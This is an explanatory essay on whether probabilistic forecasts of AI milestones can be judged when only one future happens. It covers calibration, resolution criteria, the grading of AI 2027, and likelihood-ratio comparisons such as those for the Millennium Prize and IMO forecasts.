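# Can forecasts of AI capability be evaluated when only one future happens?

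## The problem of judging a probability by one outcome

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to an event or to each possible value of a quantity. Experts, forecasting websites and betting markets publish many of these forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), such as the chance that an AI system will be able to do some piece of work by 2030. Evaluating a forecast means comparing it with what happened and deciding how much trust the forecast or the forecaster deserved. A single AI milestone provides very little to compare, because it either arrives by the date or doesn't, and nobody can rerun the years to count how often it would have arrived. Election forecasters face the same difficulty, and philosophers and statisticians were arguing about it long before anyone forecast AI.

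In August and September 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. LEAP is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeats with experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert estimate was 20.4%. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, gave 40% and explained why in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) shows that the experts also disagreed widely, with the bottom quarter putting the chance at 10% or less and the top quarter at 50% or more.

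A year later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on September 8 that OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The LEAP question has not yet resolved, or received its final answer under rules fixed in advance, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. But suppose it resolves as a yes.

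One outcome cannot show that Mayland was right and the median expert wrong. A person who gives an event a 20.4% chance expects events like it to happen about one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. If no solution had come by 2030, Mayland could have pointed out that he had given that outcome a 60% chance. A single outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

### What forecasters of AI state

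The Millennium question has the simplest form, a yes/no event with a deadline. Other forecasts concern a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way so that people can compare AI systems or follow progress over time. Several LEAP panelists cited the benchmark FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A forecaster might say that the best system will probably solve 60% of such a collection by the end of next year, with an even chance that the score lands between 45% and 75%.

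A third form of forecast spreads probability over years. On the forecasting website Metaculus (2024), 17 people forecast when an AI system working independently would settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their combined forecast had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% probability of a date before 2030 and 7.3% of a date after January 2070. A distribution like this contains a yes/no forecast for every deadline, and it is even harder to contradict than a single number because it gives some probability to almost every date.

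Readers often see only a forecast's median, which can mislead them. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters on Metaculus had predicted a proof in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. A median of 2035 still leaves half the probability for earlier years. How badly the forecast did depends on how much of that half was near 2026, which the median does not show.

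### What the number could mean

Whether 40% can be right or wrong about a one-off event depends on what kind of thing a probability is.

The most familiar account treats probability as a frequency. A coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of a long run of tosses come up heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* distinguishes two versions of this account, and in the simpler one, an outcome's probability is the share of actual cases in which it occurs. If someone tosses a coin exactly once, that share is 0 or 1, however biased the coin is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The years to 2030 also happen only once, so on this view the correct answer to the Millennium question could only be 0% or 100%, and Mayland and the median expert were both wrong whatever happened.

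The other version replaces the actual cases with an imagined endless series. Richard von Mises, who worked out a strict theory along these lines, accepted that single cases then have no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, Mayland's 40% had no meaning either. One could instead count similar events, such as other famous problems in mathematics, but different groupings give different frequencies (the reference class problem).

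Some forecasts look like frequencies but aren't, or are frequencies of the wrong thing. On the morning of the 2016 US presidential election, four forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 72%, 91%, 98% and 99%. Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, point out that the 72%, from FiveThirtyEight, was the share of simulated elections that Clinton won. It was a frequency within a model, and whether it also described the United States depended on the model's assumptions. Two weeks earlier, FiveThirtyEight's founder, Nate Silver, had said that other assumptions would move his estimate, then 85%, to anywhere between 90% and 99.8%.

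To make sense of statements like "this radium atom has a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years", Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a physical propensity, a tendency in the world itself. In his early version, the tendency belongs to a repeatable experiment and shows up as a long-run frequency, which is little help in judging a forecast for 2030, because 2030 happens only once. Later he ascribed propensities to the whole physical situation on a particular occasion. On this view, the laboratories, their computers and the mathematicians' half-finished ideas together had a definite tendency in September 2025 to produce a solution by 2030, and a forecast of 40% was right if it matched that tendency.

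Nobody can measure a single event's propensity, or tendency to occur, because one success is compatible with any propensity above zero. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about single-case propensities are untestable and therefore "metaphysical rather than scientific". According to David Lewis, a deterministic world has no chances between 0 and 1. If our world is deterministic, the true probability of the outcome was already 0 or 1 in 2025.

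Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti instead treated probability as the forecaster's degree of belief, which can be reasonable even about matters that are already settled. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against a wrist. The coin has landed, and "50%" describes the flipper's ignorance. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a dinner on November 19 at which someone asked how long an AI proof would take and suggested several more years. Aaronson answered that one should no longer be sure of such things. By Alpöge's timeline, the proof was already three days old. There was no tendency left to estimate, but a guest who gave a low probability to a proof that month could still have been reasonable.

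De Finetti measured belief by betting. Your probability for an event is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays out if the event happens. In March 2025, for example, the mathematician Daniel Litt and the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu bet on whether AI working on its own would be able by 2030 to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. In effect Besiroglu paid $250 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if AI succeeds, a price of 25%. If both were betting on their beliefs, Litt's probability was 25% or lower and Besiroglu's was 25% or higher. Besiroglu also opened a play-money market on the question, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (2025),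 where the price has stood at 63%.

A strict subjectivist can hardly call any of these numbers wrong. The theory requires only that a person's probabilities fit together and that the person follow a rule for updating them on new evidence. Someone who gives 40% to an AI solution by 2030 and 70% to its absence fails the first requirement. They would pay $40 and $70 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $100, and lose $10 whatever happened. But a forecaster could give the Millennium question either 1% or 99% and meet both requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes such a view for lacking "an analogue of truth".

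Ramsey himself wanted more than consistency. He argued that if someone habitually infers from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome, their confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. He was judging the habit across all the toadstools it covers, so no single case has to be repeated. Timothy Williamson instead holds that a hypothesis has a probability given the present evidence, regardless of what anyone believes or how things turn out. On this view, a forecast could be wrong on the day its author made it. But Williamson declines to say how to measure this probability, and some philosophers doubt that it exists.

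Crane and Martin propose not interpreting middling probabilities at all. They would set a small threshold, such as 5%, and read a forecast only as ruling out any outcome given a lower probability. By this rule, the forecasters who gave Clinton a 72% or 91% chance of winning ruled out nobody, while those who gave her 98% or 99% wrongly ruled out Donald Trump. The rule makes it clear whether a forecast that gives an outcome a very low probability was right or wrong. Mowshowitz reproduces such a forecast, in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. But the rule treats 20.4% and 40% as the same forecast, and we wanted to judge the difference between them.

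### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether 40% was a good forecast may be asking whether the number was correct, whether the forecaster is calibrated, whether the forecaster beat a rival or a simple rule, or whether the reasoning was sound. The last three questions can have answers even though only one future happens, but the first seems to require more than one. If the correct number is a frequency or a propensity, one would have to rerun the years from 2025 to 2030 many times to find it. If it is a degree of belief, there may be no correct number to find.

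A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. The events can all be different and none has to recur, because calibration is measured across many forecasts. Crane and Martin describe FiveThirtyEight's 72% for Clinton as something that could be a frequency of this kind, the share of events that happen when the method gives them 72%. That frequency would cover all such events together and would not show whether 72% was the right number for Clinton.

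A calibrated forecaster must regularly see events happen that they thought less than 50% likely. After the 2016 election, some commentators defended the forecasters by pointing out that a 70% chance of one result leaves a 30% chance of the opposite. That is true, but the same defence applies whenever a forecaster who didn't claim certainty is wrong, even a bad forecaster. It is useful only if we can also check how often the forecaster's other 70% forecasts came true.

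A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If ten of twenty AI milestones arrive on time, a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. So is a forecaster who gave 80% to ten of them, of which eight arrived, and 20% to the other ten, of which two arrived. The second forecaster is far more useful because their forecasts have better discrimination, which is the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

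Comparing two forecasters requires only their forecasts and the outcome. If the Millennium question resolves as a yes, Mayland will have assigned that outcome nearly twice the probability that the median expert did (a likelihood ratio of about two). He will have forecast this event better, but a lead of that size on one question is weak evidence that he will forecast the next one better.

A forecast can also be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that a skilled forecaster should beat. FRI's interviewer suggested one to Mayland based on the rate of solutions so far, which is one problem in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves another within five years is about 18%, only slightly below the median expert's forecast of 20.4%. Mayland thought the baseline was too high because the problems are on average about a century old, but he raised his own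 forecast to 40% for other reasons.

One can examine those reasons without waiting for 2030. Mayland gave the 2027 deadline a 2% chance because, under the Clay Institute's rules, a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count by then. The median expert gave it 10%. Mayland's reasoning was plainly better, as anyone could have checked in 2025, unless the experts were reading the question more loosely, which he thought possible. His case for 2030 is harder to judge. It relied most on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The press later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved that problem, close to the time Hassabis had suggested.

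How much we can learn by examining a forecaster's reasons depends on the event. In the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recognise three possible grounds for a probability: similar past cases, a theory good enough to calculate from, and the forecaster's own judgement. They find no usable past cases and no such theory for human extinction caused by AI, and they argue that a good record on other subjects would not show skill on this one. Forecasters of milestones in mathematics can reason from earlier problems and earlier AI results, although the experts still disagreed in 2025. Many of those with low forecasts thought that a Millennium problem would take deep conceptual breakthroughs beyond the AI of the day, which was a reasonable view before it was tested.

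The reasoning behind a forecast can prove wrong before the outcome is known. Litt conceded the bet in August 2026, more than three years early, though he said AI had not yet met the bet's terms. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and that it would first have to acquire skills that human mathematicians had and the models lacked. He told Be Giant that the models had acquired some of those skills more easily than he expected, and that others were unnecessary.

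## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked

Litt could concede before AI had met the terms of the bet because two people can end a bet whenever they both agree to. A published forecast has many readers, all of whom need to be able to tell years later whether the event happened. Careful forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what counts as the event and who decides whether it happened.

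Without such rules, a forecast can come due with no agreed way to grade it. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to state this more exactly before arguing against it. Now that the period has begun, a supporter can point to the mathematical proofs of 2026, but a sceptic can ask about the other disciplines, how many count as "most", and whether a system has "emerged" if only its makers can use it.

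### The event, the threshold and the date

A forecaster first chooses whether to forecast an event or a quantity. An event, such as "AI solves a Millennium problem", suits a reader whose decision depends on a yes or no answer. A quantity, such as the best benchmark score at the end of the year, usually gives more information about the forecaster and shows how far off the forecast was. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, analysed a survey in which the AI Digest project asked 421 people to make forecasts for 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. At least half the forecasters would have been right if the AI Digest had asked only whether the score would pass 80%, but the same people would have been wrong if it had asked about 85%.

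A forecast is hard to check if nobody can observe the event it predicts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition is clear, but no company has to make that choice, so an outsider would have to infer the answer from other signs. The forecast also applies only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, nobody can grade the forecast.

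A forecast should use a threshold that the available measurements are precise enough to check. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that its progress was about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

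Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The evidence is consistent with both statements. It would easily have settled a question about a fourfold speed-up, but a forecaster who picks thresholds only because they are easy to measure may end up answering questions that aren't useful.

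Without a deadline, a prediction that something will happen can never be shown wrong, because the forecaster can always say that the event is still to come. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. The 2019 edition graded this a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls, so the same prediction with a longer deadline would have been a hit.

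### A proof or a prize

The deadline must also refer to one definite moment, and "AI solves a Millennium problem" could refer to several. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, in a form that anyone can check by computer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. That settled whether AI had found a correct proof, but a question about the prize can't be settled until the Clay Institute decides whether to award it.

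The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires a two-year wait, which normally starts when a refereed journal of worldwide repute publishes the solution. The solution must also win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee, which must report before any award. If a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the prize could not come before mid-2029. If refereeing lasted into 2028, it could not come before 2030. Someone who in 2025 correctly predicted the month of the proof could therefore still lose a bet that the prize would be awarded by 2030.

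The institute may also never award the prize, for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. It can withhold the prize if it cannot decide who deserves the credit, and Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's models drew on the work of two mathematicians. The rules allow the prize to go to one person or to several solvers "or their heirs", and do not mention AI. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize, but this may not matter because the institute accepts no submissions and follows the literature itself.

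Forecasters still had good reasons to choose the prize when they wrote these questions. An award is an unambiguous public event, and it spares the people who run a forecasting website from judging a proof. When a computer can check the proof, that advantage is much smaller and the delay is harder to justify.

The same proof can resolve similar questions differently, depending on their wording. Solflare's market *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* pays out only on an official award, and only for "a positive proof as originally stated", which excludes disproofs. OpenAI proved that a fluid can blow up. The official problem description includes that statement, and the Clay Institute accepts an answer in either direction, but a trader could argue that the proof disproves the claim that fluids always flow smoothly and so doesn't count. Solflare has listed an award before 2030 at 38%,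 a price that reflects guesses about journals, committees and this clause as well as about mathematics. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* instead requires a "formally accepted proof", so the answer may depend on how quickly a proof is accepted. Questions also differ on how much of the work AI must do. The LEAP question counts substantial help from AI, so Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis could qualify, while the Metaculus question requires a system that works independently.

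Whoever decides the answer to a forecasting question should know the facts and have no stake in the answer, but few people meet both conditions. Anthropic knows the most about its own models and judges whether they have crossed its thresholds. METR's outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative in assessing the speed-up. If a forecasting question relied on METR's estimate, the judge would be independent, but outsiders could check only part of its reasoning.

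### When the source changes or disappears

The AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion by its models from medium to high during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it used to rate such risks, so the question had no yes-or-no answer to compare the forecasts with.

The writer of a question can prepare for its source disappearing or changing its definitions by naming a second source, or a panel that would apply the old definition. The question can then still be resolved, but somebody has to make a judgement. Cancelling it is simpler and often fairer to people who forecast what one particular company would announce. But cancellations can distort a track record if sources tend to vanish for reasons connected with the answer. For instance, if companies dropped risk categories just as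 their models were approaching the higher level, the cancelled questions would mostly be ones about to resolve as yes.

More often the source remains available but changes. The maintainers of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, altered most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecasting period. Epoch AI first gave the final score as 66.3% and later as 72.6%. Since the median forecast was 60%, the correction doubled the forecasters' error. On FrontierMath, forecasters started from OpenAI's own measurement of about 24%, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, in which the same model had scored at most about 18.7%. The final score of 40.7% was therefore a gain of either 17 or 22 points. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, the final score came from a model tested on only five of them, and newer models that might have done better had no score.

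Resolution criteria can prevent some of this by naming the version of the benchmark, the organisation that runs it and the date on which the score counts, but they cannot ensure that the benchmark stays useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

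### Hits, partials and misses

Even well-worded predictions reveal little about calibration if they come without probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, and counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It never edits a prediction after publishing it, and it gives a reason for every verdict. A partial is a prediction that went in the right direction but failed a condition, for example because it named the wrong company for the right trend, or because events came close to a threshold without crossing it.

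The hit rate is 48% if partials count for nothing, 57% if they count as half, and 67% if they count in full. For the 2025 predictions alone, with two hits, five partials and three misses, the rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how partials are counted. The authors grade the predictions themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

Even if everyone accepts the 48% hit rate, it doesn't show whether the authors were well calibrated, because that depends on how likely they thought each prediction was. They were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, badly overconfident if they privately felt 80% sure, and far too cautious if they gave each one a 20% chance. Nor does the hit rate show much about skill, because it also depends on how hard the predictions were. As the authors point out, someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would have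 a high hit rate but tell readers nothing.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, presents its forecast as a story that describes AI progress in detail through 2027. In the story, an AI company develops a system in March 2027 that surpasses the company's best engineers at every coding task, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted the story to be concrete enough for readers to check.

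Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, did the first full check of it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each quantity in the scenario, where 1 means that progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had the leading AI company reaching $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI took until October, about six months, so its value grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

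The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted 15 predictions into categories, such as computing power and benchmark scores, and averaged across the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace but which they considered less central to AI progress. That argument is reasonable, and it lowered their own scenario's grade. But they had not fixed the weights in the scenario itself, so a critic or an admirer could have chosen different ones.

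They settled on about 65% and used it to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario appeared 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same progress takes about 32 months, so the events the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would come in late 2027.

In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% on preliminary data, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. By then their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was clearly too high, at 85% on SWE-bench Verified when the best real score was 74.5%. The organisation had also removed predictions about computing power, so the net effect of the removals is hard to guess, but part of the change from 65% may come from grading a different set of predictions.

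One of the graded predictions was plotted incorrectly. The scenario included a graph of AI's coding "time horizon", the length of programming task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters meant each doubling of this length to come 15% faster than the one before. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that their code instead applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the length, which made the curve rise too steeply in 2025. Real progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the forecasters' model that reached the coding milestone in March 2027. The fair grade for the forecast that readers saw is 0.66, but the 1.04 figure is some evidence that the model was better than the graph. However, the forecasters chose that path after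 some of the results were known.

The scenario also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, but its starting estimate was wrong. After publication, a METR study led the authors to lower their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year. The AI Futures Project has suggested that this makes the grade unfairly harsh. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI speeds up research by 10% and predicts 30% a year later, when the true figures are 0% and 10%. After a year, the true speed-up has only reached the forecaster's starting estimate, yet it has risen by half the predicted amount, and a single multiplier cannot express both facts.

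Three months later, the verdict on this prediction reversed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimates vary widely, so the verdict could change again.

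Authors who grade themselves have an interest in a good result, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded some of the story's descriptive passages generously. The scenario had companies giving instructions to coding agents through the chat programs Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo found little sign of this specifically but judged the prediction correct in spirit. They graded the numerical predictions more strictly than at least one outsider did. *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress only about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, which amounts to five months' progress in six, or about 83% of the scenario's pace.

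A pace of 65% or 75% is harder to interpret as evidence about the authors' beliefs, because they expected reality to move more slowly than the scenario. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, which can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The scenario reached that milestone in 23 months. Reaching it by the middle of 2028 would require about 59% of the scenario's pace, and reaching it by the middle of 2030 about 37%. If the pace stayed steady, a grade of 65% would therefore mean that AI was behind the scenario but ahead of both medians.

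The grading can therefore show which trends the authors judged well and how far to shift the scenario's dates, but not whether they are calibrated, because the scenario gives no probabilities for its events. Their later forecasts do include probabilities. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030.

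## What a single outcome can show

If no Automated Coder arrives by January 2027, that outcome can show how far to shift trust between forecasters, though not whether Kokotajlo's 10% was correct. Kokotajlo would gain trust relative to a rival who had said 40%, because he gave a 90% chance to what happened and the rival gave it only 60%.

### The likelihood ratio

The size of the shift follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose you are deciding whether to rely on forecaster A or forecaster B, and then an event E happens. Let P(A) be the probability you gave beforehand to A being the one to rely on. After the event, it should become

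P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

P(E | A) is the probability of the event if A is the one to rely on, which is simply the number A published. The same equation holds for B. Dividing A's equation by B's gives

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds between the two forecasters before the event, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The fraction linking them is the likelihood ratio, the probability A gave to what happened divided by the probability B gave it. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio uses the probabilities they gave to its not happening. P(E), the overall probability of the event, was in both equations and cancelled out, so we can compare two forecasters without knowing how likely the event really was.

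In the Automated Coder example, the ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Someone who had trusted Kokotajlo and the rival equally would now give Kokotajlo 60% of their trust. The table shows the same calculation for an event that happens after the rival gave it a 50% chance.

| Forecaster said | Likelihood ratio against the rival | Share of trust, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 17% |
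| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 64% |

Two forecasters can be compared by the probability each gave to what happened. If one says 50%, the other can get ahead by at most a factor of two on a single question, even by saying 100%, but can fall behind by any factor. Someone who says 1% falls behind by a factor of 50 if the event happens and gets ahead by a factor of just under two if it doesn't.

### The Olympiad gold medal

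The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal (Mowshowitz, 2025, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Three years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

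The likelihood ratio is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, in favour of the experts. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts about 79% of their trust. Someone who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much as the experts should now trust both groups about equally. If AI had not won gold, the ratio would have favoured the superforecasters by only 97.7/91.4, or about 1.07.

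The 79% does not mean that 8.6% was probably the right number. Both groups thought a gold medal unlikely, and a forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten them both, with a probability nearly six times the experts' and 22 times the superforecasters'.

The medal also depended on luck in the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the AI systems solved were rated 25 or less, and the one they failed was rated 50. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and only one other since 2000 had five problems as easy as these. Epoch AI concludes that the systems had become more reliable but had shown little new ability. In a more typical year, the same systems might have missed the gold medal, which would have put the superforecasters slightly ahead. Both groups could have allowed for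 an easy year, so the ratio is still a fair measure of who forecast the medal better, but it is weaker evidence about who understood AI progress better.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had disagreed in public about the same medal. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the predictions they made in November 2021. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%" that AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. Christiano put 4% on an AI solving the contest's hardest problem and added, "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold' instead of 'solves hardest problem.'"

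A forecast of "at least 16%" is awkward to score. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky could have said he meant 40%, five times Christiano's number, and after a failure he could have said he meant 16%. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit for a success, so that he would also lose more for a failure. After emailing Yudkowsky about it, Christiano took the forecast to be exactly 16%.

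The ratio would then be 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour if AI won gold, and 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour if it didn't. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would get one bit of "epistemic credit" if AI won gold, and Christiano an eighth of a bit if it didn't. AI won gold, and Christiano conceded. Someone who had trusted them equally should have moved from 50% to 67% for Yudkowsky.

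Even a ratio of 2 may be too high, because Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast slightly different events. Christiano gave 8% to an AI built before the contest in July, while Yudkowsky gave 16% to a capability that existed by the end of the year. In a comment on the play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he would probably have said 10% if AI companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of December. That would lower the ratio to 1.6.

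A reader of Christiano's post made a more basic objection. Christiano had first written that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. The reader thought a 5% increase was more accurate, since neither man had studied the Olympiad in depth. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours' thought by each of them, but people wanted to know whose general view of AI was right. Answering that would require the probability that each view implies when worked out carefully. If Christiano's view really implied 11.6% and Yudkowsky's 12.4%, the ratio would be 1.07, and the medal would be almost no evidence about which view to hold.

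Christiano also did well on the forecast he cared about more. Neither AI system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under the rule he had set in advance, and Mowshowitz points out that Christiano's doubts had largely been about that problem. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so we can't compute a ratio.

One outcome can also change a forecaster's own predictions about other events. Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies he thought a gold medal twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. By the same arithmetic, a failure to win gold by 2025 should have lowered his 25% to just under 24%. Because he wrote down the 40% beforehand, readers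 could check whether he later changed his mind as much as he had said he would.

### When a forecast is nearly refuted

A likelihood ratio requires a rival forecast for comparison. Without one, a single outcome counts heavily against a forecaster only if the forecaster had called it nearly impossible. This relies on Cournot's principle, that an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the principle to Jacob Bernoulli's work of 1713. In 1843 Antoine-Augustin Cournot added that probability theory has meaning in the physical world only through this principle. His example was a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but which nobody will ever see.

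The principle also works in reverse, so if a forecaster gives an event a tiny probability and it happens, we have grounds to reject that probability. Shafer and Vovk distinguish this strong form, which concerns a single trial, from a weak form, which says that very improbable events happen very rarely in repeated trials. Only the strong form helps with a history that happens only once. Even then, the outcome doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because improbable events can still happen.

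Mathematicians have disagreed about how small the probability must be. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix the limit and mentioned 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as candidates. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, and Émile Borel chose 1 in a million for events on a human scale. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad is above all of these limits, so the outcome would not refute their forecast under any of them. Under a looser limit of 5%, it would refute the superforecasters' forecast but not those of the domain experts or Christiano. That limit would also count against many good forecasters, because someone who correctly gives 4% to each of 25 events should expect one of them to happen.

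An XPT question due to resolve in 2030 comes closer to a real test. Forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave this 1% and the domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. A yes would also put the superforecasters' forecast right at Bernoulli's loosest limit.

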